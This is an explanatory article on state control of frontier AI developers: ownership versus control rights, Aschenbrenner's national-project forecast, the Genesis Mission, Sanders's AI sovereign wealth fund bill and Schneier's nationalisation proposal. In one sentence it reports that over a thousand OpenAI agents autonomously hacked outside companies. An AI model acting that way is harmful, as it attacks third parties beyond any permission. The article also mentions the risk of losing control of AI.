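# Nationalised AI development and government control of AI research teams

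## What it means for a state to control an AI research team

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build the leading models, and China has its own group of private and partly state-backed developers. Governments care who directs these companies because the same model can draft a customer's letters and search a foreign network for weaknesses. A state that wants control of the technology can found a laboratory, buy shares in a company, become a customer the company depends on, or forbid it to release a product. Nationalisation is the best-known term for these measures, but it properly describes only one of them.

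A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the file has the model without the money and years of work that went into making it. But a government that has the file does not necessarily control the team that made it, which can also make the next, better model.

Nationalisation means the transfer of a private company, or of its assets, into state ownership. Soft nationalisation means growing government control over a company that stays in private ownership. The boundary between soft nationalisation and ordinary regulation is unclear. Banks and drug makers are heavily regulated but are not usually called nationalised, so the term is useful only where officials gain a say over decisions that companies ordinarily make for themselves. Centralisation means merging several developers into one project, whoever owns it. Nationalisation and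 centralisation can each happen without the other, though people often conflate them. A government could buy one company and leave its rivals competing, and several companies could pool their work in a joint venture with no state shareholder. A state-linked research team is any team building AI that a government wholly or partly owns, funds, contracts with or can direct.

### Ownership and control can come apart

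A state can own part of a company without controlling its research. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake for about $8.9 billion, with money that Washington had already awarded the company under two chip programmes. The government got no board seat and no right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on shareholder matters, with limited exceptions. It could not use its shares to stop Intel's managers from dropping a research programme. Intel does not develop frontier AI, but a government could take the same kind of stake in a company that does.

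The U.S. government can veto certain decisions at U.S. Steel, unlike at the company where its $8.9 billion bought almost no say. To win approval for its purchase of U.S. Steel, the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel agreed to give the government a golden share, a small special share that carries veto rights. A memo by the law firm Cravath, drawing on press reports, describes a single share that the government cannot sell and that has no economic benefit but carries extraordinary governance rights. According to the Pittsburgh news outlet PublicSource, the decisions the president can veto include cuts to Nippon's promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, plant closures, and the transfer of production or jobs abroad. He can also appoint an independent director. In an official letter, Trump (2025) stated that he holds the share as president and that it lets him oversee the company's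 activities.

A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an online essay about how Washington might gain control of AI developers, argues that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* replaces the question of nationalisation with more specific ones about custody, access, release authority and the final right to decide. If that final right is split into its parts, there are six control rights, and a government can hold any one of them without the others.

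### The six control rights

Custody is possession of the weights. A ministry with a copy on its own machines can keep running the model even if the company objects, changes its mind or goes bankrupt. A weaker form of custody is the power to stop the weights from leaving the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a US law on foreign threats, under which the government could block a company from moving funds, equipment or intellectual property such as weights abroad. Unlike nationalisation, this needs no vote in Congress, but it doesn't give the government a copy of the weights.

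Access is the right to run the model, which a user can have without having a copy of its weights. A 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the federal government 30 days with a new model before its release, for classified testing. The company keeps the weights throughout. This access may not stay voluntary, however. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access, whatever the order's formal terms.

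The right to set permitted uses is separate from the right of access. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed this right in early 2026. The Pentagon already had Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Release is the decision whether, when and in what form to make a model available to the public. In 2026 the US government directed that access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, be temporarily restricted, because officials believed they knew of a way round its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm. The Cairo Review considers the flaw less troubling than the lack of any settled answer to who had the authority to decide. Cloud providers, intelligence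 agencies, the developer and the White House seem to have improvised a procedure.

Control over research direction covers what a team works on next and what it must leave alone. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote that Beijing appeared to be steering the internet company Tencent towards computer vision for medical imaging and its rival Baidu towards self-driving cars, without owning either. A government can also use this control to delay or stop work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a plan on 30 November 2026. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop further capabilities, and the authorities could lengthen the wait considerably. They could also halt training or deployment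 above certain capability thresholds if safety assurances were missing, even without imminent danger.

A state may also control whom the team hires, who needs a security clearance, who may travel and who may leave for a rival. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that about 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research. The number is probably larger now, but the difficulty of relying on a few people persists wherever a small group has knowledge that nobody has written down. Staff can also deprive the state of a right that their employer was willing to sell. More than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on "warfare technologies", and Google decided not to renew its contract with the Pentagon.

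### The ties through which states acquire them

The closest tie between a state and a research team is the state-founded laboratory, where the government hires the staff and pays for the work from the start. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, employed nobody in 1941 and more than 100,000 people within three years. Hogarth puts its cost at $25 billion in 2016 dollars. A looser tie is a grant of money or of compute, the processing power that training requires. Such a grant can lead to an equity stake, a share of the company's ownership with or without votes. India supports domestic developers with grants, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, as a result. In the United States, government equity stakes have become common outside AI. CBS News'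 *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (December 2026) takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

A defence contract buys a service, and its terms determine what other control the state gets. Licensing and security powers rest on law, so the state can use them without buying anything or getting the developer's consent. China makes developers file and register their models. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority over other business.

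The remaining tie is the presence of people from a ruling party or an intelligence service. The Cairo Review lists party-state channels among the ways Beijing shapes corporate behaviour. For the United States, it mentions a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, who joined OpenAI's board, and Anthropic engineers who work on cyber operations inside the NSA. This tie is the hardest to measure because such people have no formal authority beyond that of their posts, and outsiders can seldom tell how much influence they have in practice.

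Three hypothetical teams of equal skill illustrate the differences. The first is an institute that a ministry founded and funds. The second is a private company with a large defence contract, under which its model runs on a secure government network. The third is a private company in which a public investment fund holds 5 percent of the shares, without voting rights, on terms much like Intel's.

| Control right | State-founded institute | Private company with a large defence contract | Private company part-owned by a public fund |
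|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Yes, until the institute publishes them | Only if the contract gives the government its own copy | No |
| Access | Yes | Yes, while the contract lasts | Only as an ordinary customer |
| Permitted uses | Yes | Shared: both sides must agree to the terms | No |
| Release | Yes | No, except for versions made for the military | No |
| Research direction | Yes, through budgets and appointments | In part, through what the ministry pays for | No |
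| Hiring and movement of staff | Hiring and pay, but staff can resign | Clearances for those on secret work | No |

The fund's column is nearly empty and would stay that way if the fund held a larger passive stake. A single golden share with a veto over releases would change the fourth row. The table also counts only formal rights, but a company that depends on defence money will listen to the ministry on matters the contract never mentions. Licensing and security powers apply equally to all three teams. A state that can lawfully forbid a release has that power whether it owns all of the developer or none of it, so a government's shareholding is a poor guide to its control.

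### From "AI nationalism" to the debate of 2026

When Hogarth was writing, governments still spent far less on AI than the large technology companies did. His central prediction was that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, for three reasons: AI would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, change warfare, and eventually speed up science, so that the leading country might pull ahead of the rest in everything else too. He thought governments would feel forced to act, and he listed nine things they could do, roughly from the most to the least common so far. The list starts with funding research, setting standards and subsidising venture capital. Next come investing directly in companies and becoming their key customer, then blocking foreign takeovers, foreign investment and foreign partnerships, and finally nationalisation. He expected the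 measures at the bottom of the list to become much more common within a few years.

Hogarth's test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy the company back and make it independent again. He wanted AI to become a global public good under a non-profit international body, but thought a period of national rivalry would probably come first.

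Within a year, Canada, France and India had national AI strategies, which New Statesman (2019) discussed alongside his prediction. Critics also adopted the term. A 2021 essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, found AI nationalism mainly in the rhetoric of an "arms race", which treats AI as a contest whose winner gains economic, political and military dominance.

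Hogarth was partly right. Governments have become important customers and investors, but no state has nationalised a leading developer. Apart from a general entry on standards and regulation, he left out of his nine actions the power to stop a domestic company from releasing its own model, which became one of the most contested powers in Washington in 2026.

Ownership came back into the argument the same summer. In June Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of a "partnership" in the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, pointed out that this brought him close to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In July Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for the leading companies to give 5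 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds (state investment funds). By the end of October Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was calling for full nationalisation, arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

The debate now has four positions. Some argue that national security calls for a single government-run project like the one former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast. Others want citizens to own some or all of each company, but disagree among themselves on whether the state should also direct the companies. A third group, represented by the Cairo Review, expects governments to gain control of the developers but leave them privately owned. A fourth group opposes all three positions and defends private competition, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call a counterweight to concentrated power in a statement reported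 by Portfolio. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether the law permits a takeover, whether the researchers would keep working after one, and how much control governments already have through their ties to the developers. The rest is about whether government control of frontier AI would make a seizure of power, the theft or misuse of models, and an international race more or less likely.

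## The case for a single government-run AI project

The best-known case for a single government-run AI project is a prediction rather than a proposal. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) observed that the computing power used to train the leading models and the efficiency of training methods were each growing about threefold a year. He extended both trends and found it plausible that a model could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. That would be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Large numbers of such models could then do AI research, and he expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, by 2030.

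The essay's chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, starts from that timetable. Aschenbrenner thinks it is absurd to suppose that the US government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He says he is mainly describing what he expects to happen, though he also defends a government project as the only sane option among bad ones.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, when officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027 or 2028 some form of government project would exist. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up in record time. He imagined an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the state, the cloud providers and the AI developers, and doubted that the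 military would employ the researchers directly. The developers would merge into the project "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide the money, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials. His plan therefore requires centralisation and extensive government control, but not necessarily state ownership.

He also expected the government to act late. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort to build a bomb began only in December 1941. On this view, a few years of government neglect are not evidence that the government will never start an AI project.

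### How the forecast stands in late 2026

Some of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions have been fairly accurate. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) credits unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Even if some of those proofs turn out to be wrong, his prediction looks right for mathematics. He also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own, which is close to that example.

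The mood has also become sombre, at about the time expected. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner expected fear to lead to a crash programme to build AGI first, but much of the fear in 2026 has led to demands to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of the leading developers signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Townhall, the White House then reached an accord under which each developer agreed to admit third-party evaluators to its laboratories. No companies have merged, and no research team has moved to a secure site. His central prediction, that there will be a government project by 2028, is still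 open, as is his prediction about AI researchers, which has a 2027 deadline.

### The Commission's recommendation and Altman's remark

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, proposed something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

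The Commission's proposal resembles the Manhattan Project much less than its name suggests. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the method to the executive branch. Such contracts could leave every developer privately owned and competing with the others. The Commission endorsed the race but did not settle who would command the project, hold the model weights or decide on release.

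Some people in the AI industry have been sympathetic to the idea. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". According to Futurism, he also said he didn't know and that a government project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also considered a close partnership between governments and developers very important.

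Altman spoke a week after the Defense Department had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, had warned that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they destroyed office jobs while refusing to work with the military. Casey Newton, a host of the technology podcast Hard Fork, thought Altman did not want nationalisation, at least not yet, and was seeking an agreement to relieve the pressure. Since Altman has also defended private competition, his remark is weak evidence that he would hand OpenAI to the government.

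### What the argument assumes

The security argument rests on five premises. It holds that advanced AI will determine military power; that private firms cannot keep it from foreign intelligence services; that control by a lawful chain of command is more legitimate than control by a chief executive; that pooling computing power would lengthen America's lead; and that a single project would end the race between American firms. Four of these are factual claims, mostly about the future. The premise about command is a judgement about legitimacy, but it depends on the factual assumption that checks on government would hold.

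**Military power** is the most important part of the case, because the rest loses its urgency if AI turns out to be an ordinary commercial technology. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a war and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He has in mind superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it used them. He therefore compares AGI to nuclear weapons rather than the internet. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

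Even people who expect superintelligence can doubt that it would bring a military advantage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. They think the US government is likely to pursue a national project and that it would be too dangerous. They write that the project could fail if, for example, superintelligence could not stop an enemy from retaliating with its surviving nuclear missiles, or if the returns from automated research were too small to sustain progress. Nobody can know whether superintelligence would bring a military advantage before it exists, and Aschenbrenner argues that waiting to find out would be reckless.

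The espionage premise is easier to test. Aschenbrenner considers it almost sufficient on its own to justify a government project. If stealing model weights became the top priority of China's main intelligence service, he thinks a private company probably could not stop it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how to set up and secure a national effort, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner's remedy includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, less freedom for researchers to leave, and physical protection of data centres by the state.

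Those measures would give a government strong powers over staff and custody of the weights without requiring it to choose the research or run the company. Defence contractors already work under security rules while their own managers decide what else to build and sell. If espionage is the only problem, a government could impose protection without bringing AI development into one government-run project.

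Aschenbrenner would rather have the government command superintelligence than a company, because courts, elections, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained armed governments. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and might not need employees to help if AI had already replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner points out that Americans do not control the nuclear arsenal by giving rival companies their own arsenals.

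This is a good argument against leaving such power with one executive, but a weaker one for giving it to one government. A government with superintelligence might not need obedient officers either, and their refusal is one of the checks he relies on. He recognises part of the problem, as he doesn't want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy from Congress. Public opinion does not settle the matter. Townhall cites a September 2026 poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, which would stop a government project as well as a private one.

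Pooling researchers and chips is the part of the case that most directly requires a merger. Aschenbrenner would bring together the best Western scientists and use every available graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that trains AI). Barnett and Scher agree that centralisation could speed up a US project and extend its lead, leaving more time to deal with safety problems. But they warn that a national project could also alarm China into racing harder or threatening sabotage, which could undo some of the gain.

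The United States also leads in computing power without any merger. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which cites CNBC, the Commission's 2026 report found that the gap with China was still significant, mainly because of American restrictions on chip exports. Chinese companies had got round these restrictions by remotely using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, including in Malaysia. Closing that route might protect the lead more easily than merging rival laboratories would.

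The last premise is that a single project could more easily delay training for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a developer that might want to wait three months because tests gave ambiguous warnings about its next model. No company can safely use up its lead this way unless its competitors stop too, but a single project could make that decision for everyone in the country. Barnett and Scher oppose the project but accept this advantage, because a government that wanted to slow or halt AI would have fewer developers to coordinate.

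An antitrust exemption with enforceable terms could also let the companies pause together without merging. They have asked for an exemption so that they can coordinate on safety, a request that Townhall calls dubious. Neither a merger nor an exemption would remove pressure from abroad. In Aschenbrenner's own example, the officials considering a delay have just learned that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

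Barnett and Scher roughly compare a national project with today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as lower under a national project, because one authority could apply safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who strongly prefer a halt. Still, they show the trade-off in a national project, which would reduce the danger from having many holders of powerful AI but increase the danger from the government that controls it.

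Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that the government would run the project competently, and calls this perhaps the most important open question.

### How a national project could come about

Barnett and Scher describe several routes. The government could nationalise the domestic developers, found its own laboratory, form a public-private partnership, lead a coalition or back one favoured developer. They present these as possibilities for research and have not worked out a plan for any of them. Aschenbrenner's joint venture and the Commission's contracts would both count as partnerships, although the joint venture would merge the developers and the contracts need not.

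A partnership between the government and AI companies might begin with the aim of keeping ahead of China, then become full nationalisation once the government wanted a decisive military advantage. A company that had agreed only to a partnership could then be nationalised.

To induce companies to join, Barnett and Scher suggest help with security, payment, less bureaucracy, more computing power and better data. A government could also appeal to patriotism. Most of these inducements would probably matter more to a developer that is falling behind than to the leader. The lagging developer would get chips and a share in a success it could not achieve alone, while the leader would have to share its main advantage. But the project would need the leader most. Barnett and Scher accordingly include legal compulsion as a possible pathway, and ask how the government could prohibit projects that refuse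 to comply.

A coalition might include other countries. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their part in the chip supply chain. Other states would get some of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. Barnett and Scher add sanctions as another way to persuade reluctant governments.

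### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project. President Trump signed the order for it on 24 November 2025, as Power Magazine reported, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department now follows the president in calling AI "Super Intelligence", so the name of its "SI supercomputer", a machine for running AI, does not mean it claims to have built superintelligence.

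The Genesis Mission is building a platform for scientists. The Department of Energy plans to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The platform includes a shared service called the American Science Cloud, and GovCIO reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it. The order also required the department to review robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

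By its first anniversary, the programme included 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 national challenges and one new supercomputer, Lux, already online, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. Another, Prometheus, applies AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants.

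The participants include all 17 of the department's national laboratories and five sites in the nuclear weapons complex. The Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations in the mission's consortium in July. By late November the consortium had about 70 members, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion.

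Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that funding restricts what it can do. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also denied diverting other research money to the mission.

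These sums are far below what a project like the one Aschenbrenner describes would need. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years. Half a percent of today's roughly $30 trillion economy would be $150 billion a year. Agency and industry commitments to Genesis total about a twentieth of that.

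Genesis also differs in purpose from a frontier project, which would concentrate the best AI researchers at a closed site to train the most capable model in the world. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes Genesis as an effort to bring AI into the department's research and operations. It spreads access across hundreds of institutions so that physicists, engineers and biologists can use AI in their own work. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Genesis teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them.

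Of the six control rights, the government mainly gains access to its partners' frontier models. The developers that lend their models to Genesis can still decide what to train next and when to release it. If one of them withdrew, the department would keep its supercomputers, datasets and scientists, but it would have no frontier team of its own to build a replacement.

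## The case for public ownership of AI companies

Supporters of public ownership worry about the owners of American AI companies, while supporters of a national project worry mainly about foreign rivals. The owners could collect most of the wealth that AI creates and also decide how it changes everyone else's work. Supporters of public ownership want citizens to have some of the money and a say in the decisions. A government could meet either demand without the other. It can raise money by taxing a company heavily without owning any of it, and the U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel carries vetoes but no income.

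In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to meet both demands with a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In it, he argues that AI is a public resource because its value comes from books, computer code, research and conversations that people produced over generations. He concludes that when a public resource makes money, the public should receive a share.

The argument that the public helped create the training data does not fully justify Sanders's proposal. People all over the world wrote that material, but only Americans would receive the payments. The argument also doesn't explain why the public's share should be half rather than a tenth. An ordinary tax could also share the wealth. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's suggestion that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax,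 could pay for a universal basic income.

Shares have one financial advantage over a tax on profits, because many AI companies have valuable stock but no profits yet. Sanders wants shares for a better reason, because they carry votes. He told reporters that he wanted to go further than Sam Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI.

### How the Sanders plan would work

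Sanders calls his measure a one-time tax of 50 percent, which companies would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

The tax would apply to every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes could no longer outvote everyone else. Whenever a company later issued shares, even to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. A company that handed over too few would face a penalty calculated at 60 percent instead of 50, which could give the government a majority.

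Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would have to pay. Under the bill, AI includes data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate the AI part.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. OpenAI's valuation in March was $852 billion, and AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. Half of each company would add up to about $900 billion, or about an eighth of the fund. Much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and other technology companies.

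The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. If it were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the bill bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders has acknowledged that many of them are not yet profitable, so they look unable to fund a $1,000 payment in the near term, even if his valuation is right.

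A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the fund's shares, publish its votes at least quarterly, and use the shares to win as many board seats as it could. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for losses caused by pursuing these goals.

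Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline wrongly describes a yearly payment as monthly, calls this self-defeating. It argues that companies that act against their own financial interests will not stay profitable enough to support a fund. That overstates the problem, since solvency is one of the five goals and a company can give up some profit without going bankrupt. But the conflict is real, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a commission that blocked a lucrative but dangerous model would also cut the payment that every voter receives.

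Another clause could stop the commission from acting on the kind of danger that Sanders fears. The clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If commissioners thought the next generation of models was unsafe, they might want OpenAI and Anthropic to delay together, which the clause appears to forbid.

Congress has not voted on the bill. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee in June. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

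### Schneier's plan for companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should wait, and nationalise the leading AI companies only if investors give up on them. They think investors may eventually decide that these companies will never make enough money. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, when better ones appear. The best models also perform much alike, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. A company could therefore collapse even if millions of people used its products.

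If that happened, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over the company and split it in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Investors would not get a generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. The laboratory would train open models on properly licensed data and stop pursuing AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a secret crash programme to build it.

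The state would gain far more control under this plan than under Senator Sanders's bill, including custody of the weights and the power to choose what research is done. It would also inherit the losses. Lichtenberg cites a report that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Losses that size at a public laboratory would use up about 7 percent of the $200 billion in research and development funding that Schneier and his co-author say Congress manages. The two writers would have the laboratory spend less on training, which would save money but might leave it with an outdated model.

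One reader objected in a comment on the essay that private buyers would acquire the parts of a failed company without government help. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a cloud provider or a rival might well outbid the state if the staff and products are as valuable as the essay claims. Another reader objected that the present administration would not run the laboratories for the public good. The essay does not fully answer this, because a market crash could come under any president.

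A collapse also looked more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic in mid-2026. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualised revenue approaching $47 billion.

### What the Trump administration owns and what it has only discussed

The administration's version of public ownership is mostly about money, and officials have worked out few of the details. In June 2026 they held preliminary talks with AI executives, including Altman, about companies voluntarily giving the government shares. Trump told reporters, "I have spoken to all of them." Returns from the shares would go to public purposes, perhaps including dividends for citizens. Fortune (2026), citing the news site NOTUS, reports that Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025.

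The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Fortune, citing Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent of its shares was at an early stage. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculates that such a stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. A fund that paid out 5 percent of that sum each year, as Sanders proposes, would give each American about $6.

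The government's existing stakes, such as its passive holding in Intel and its golden share in U.S. Steel, are in other industries. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake. Only 15 of these deals have closed and four have partly closed, while the other 22 have only been announced. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant, which is the right to buy shares later.

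Cato counts each company once and leaves out stakes in joint ventures, such as a gallium project at a refinery owned by the aluminium producer Alcoa. CBS News cites a February estimate that the government had committed about $10 billion, mainly to Intel. The other deals it lists are with chipmakers, steel companies and mining companies, none of which develops frontier AI.

Officials have only floated the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, the chip designer whose products train most frontier models. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reported that Bessent rejected the idea in August 2025 because he did not think Nvidia needed financial support. On 23 November 2026 Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably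 not too late".

By 1 December, White House officials were telling Semafor that he was serious. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that nobody had raised the idea with Nvidia and that no size, structure or timing had emerged. Nvidia has no government grants comparable to Intel's to convert into shares, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes, so officials would need another way to acquire a stake.

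### What each kind of stake lets a government decide

Suppose an AI company worth $852 billion plans to release a new model next month, but officials would rather it wait and spend the time on safety research. Their options would depend on the terms of the government's stake in the company.

| Government's stake | Value of the stake | Learns of the plan in advance | Can stop the release | Can order the safety research |
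|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in non-voting shares | $42.6 billion | No | No | No |
| 10% on Intel's passive terms | $85.2 billion | No | No | No |
| One golden share with a veto over releases | Nothing | Yes, because the company must ask | Yes | No |
| 50% with half the board seats | $426 billion | Yes, through its directors | Only if the board decides on releases | Only if another director agrees |

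Doubling the stake from 5 to 10 percent earns the government another $42.6 billion but gives it no more control. The golden share has no monetary value but lets the government block the release. However, its power depends entirely on its wording, and a copy of the U.S. Steel share at an AI company would not cover the release of a new model.

With half the seats on a company's board, the government could block decisions but not make them alone. Managers usually decide when to release a product, and an evenly split board cannot pass a rule that reserves the decision for itself. The government's directors could still refuse to approve a budget or a new chief executive, so managers would find it hard to ignore them. One more seat would let the government give managers orders. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Senate candidate's AI plan, calls for "democratic" control of half of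 each frontier developer's board plus one seat.

Presidents can also pressure a company without the government owning any of it. Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, days before the two agreed on the government's stake. In November 2026 the White House helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, in which the government had no stake. Such pressure might grow under the Sanders plan. The American Action Forum expects that fear of retaliation would change how a company's private directors voted too.

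### Objections and replies

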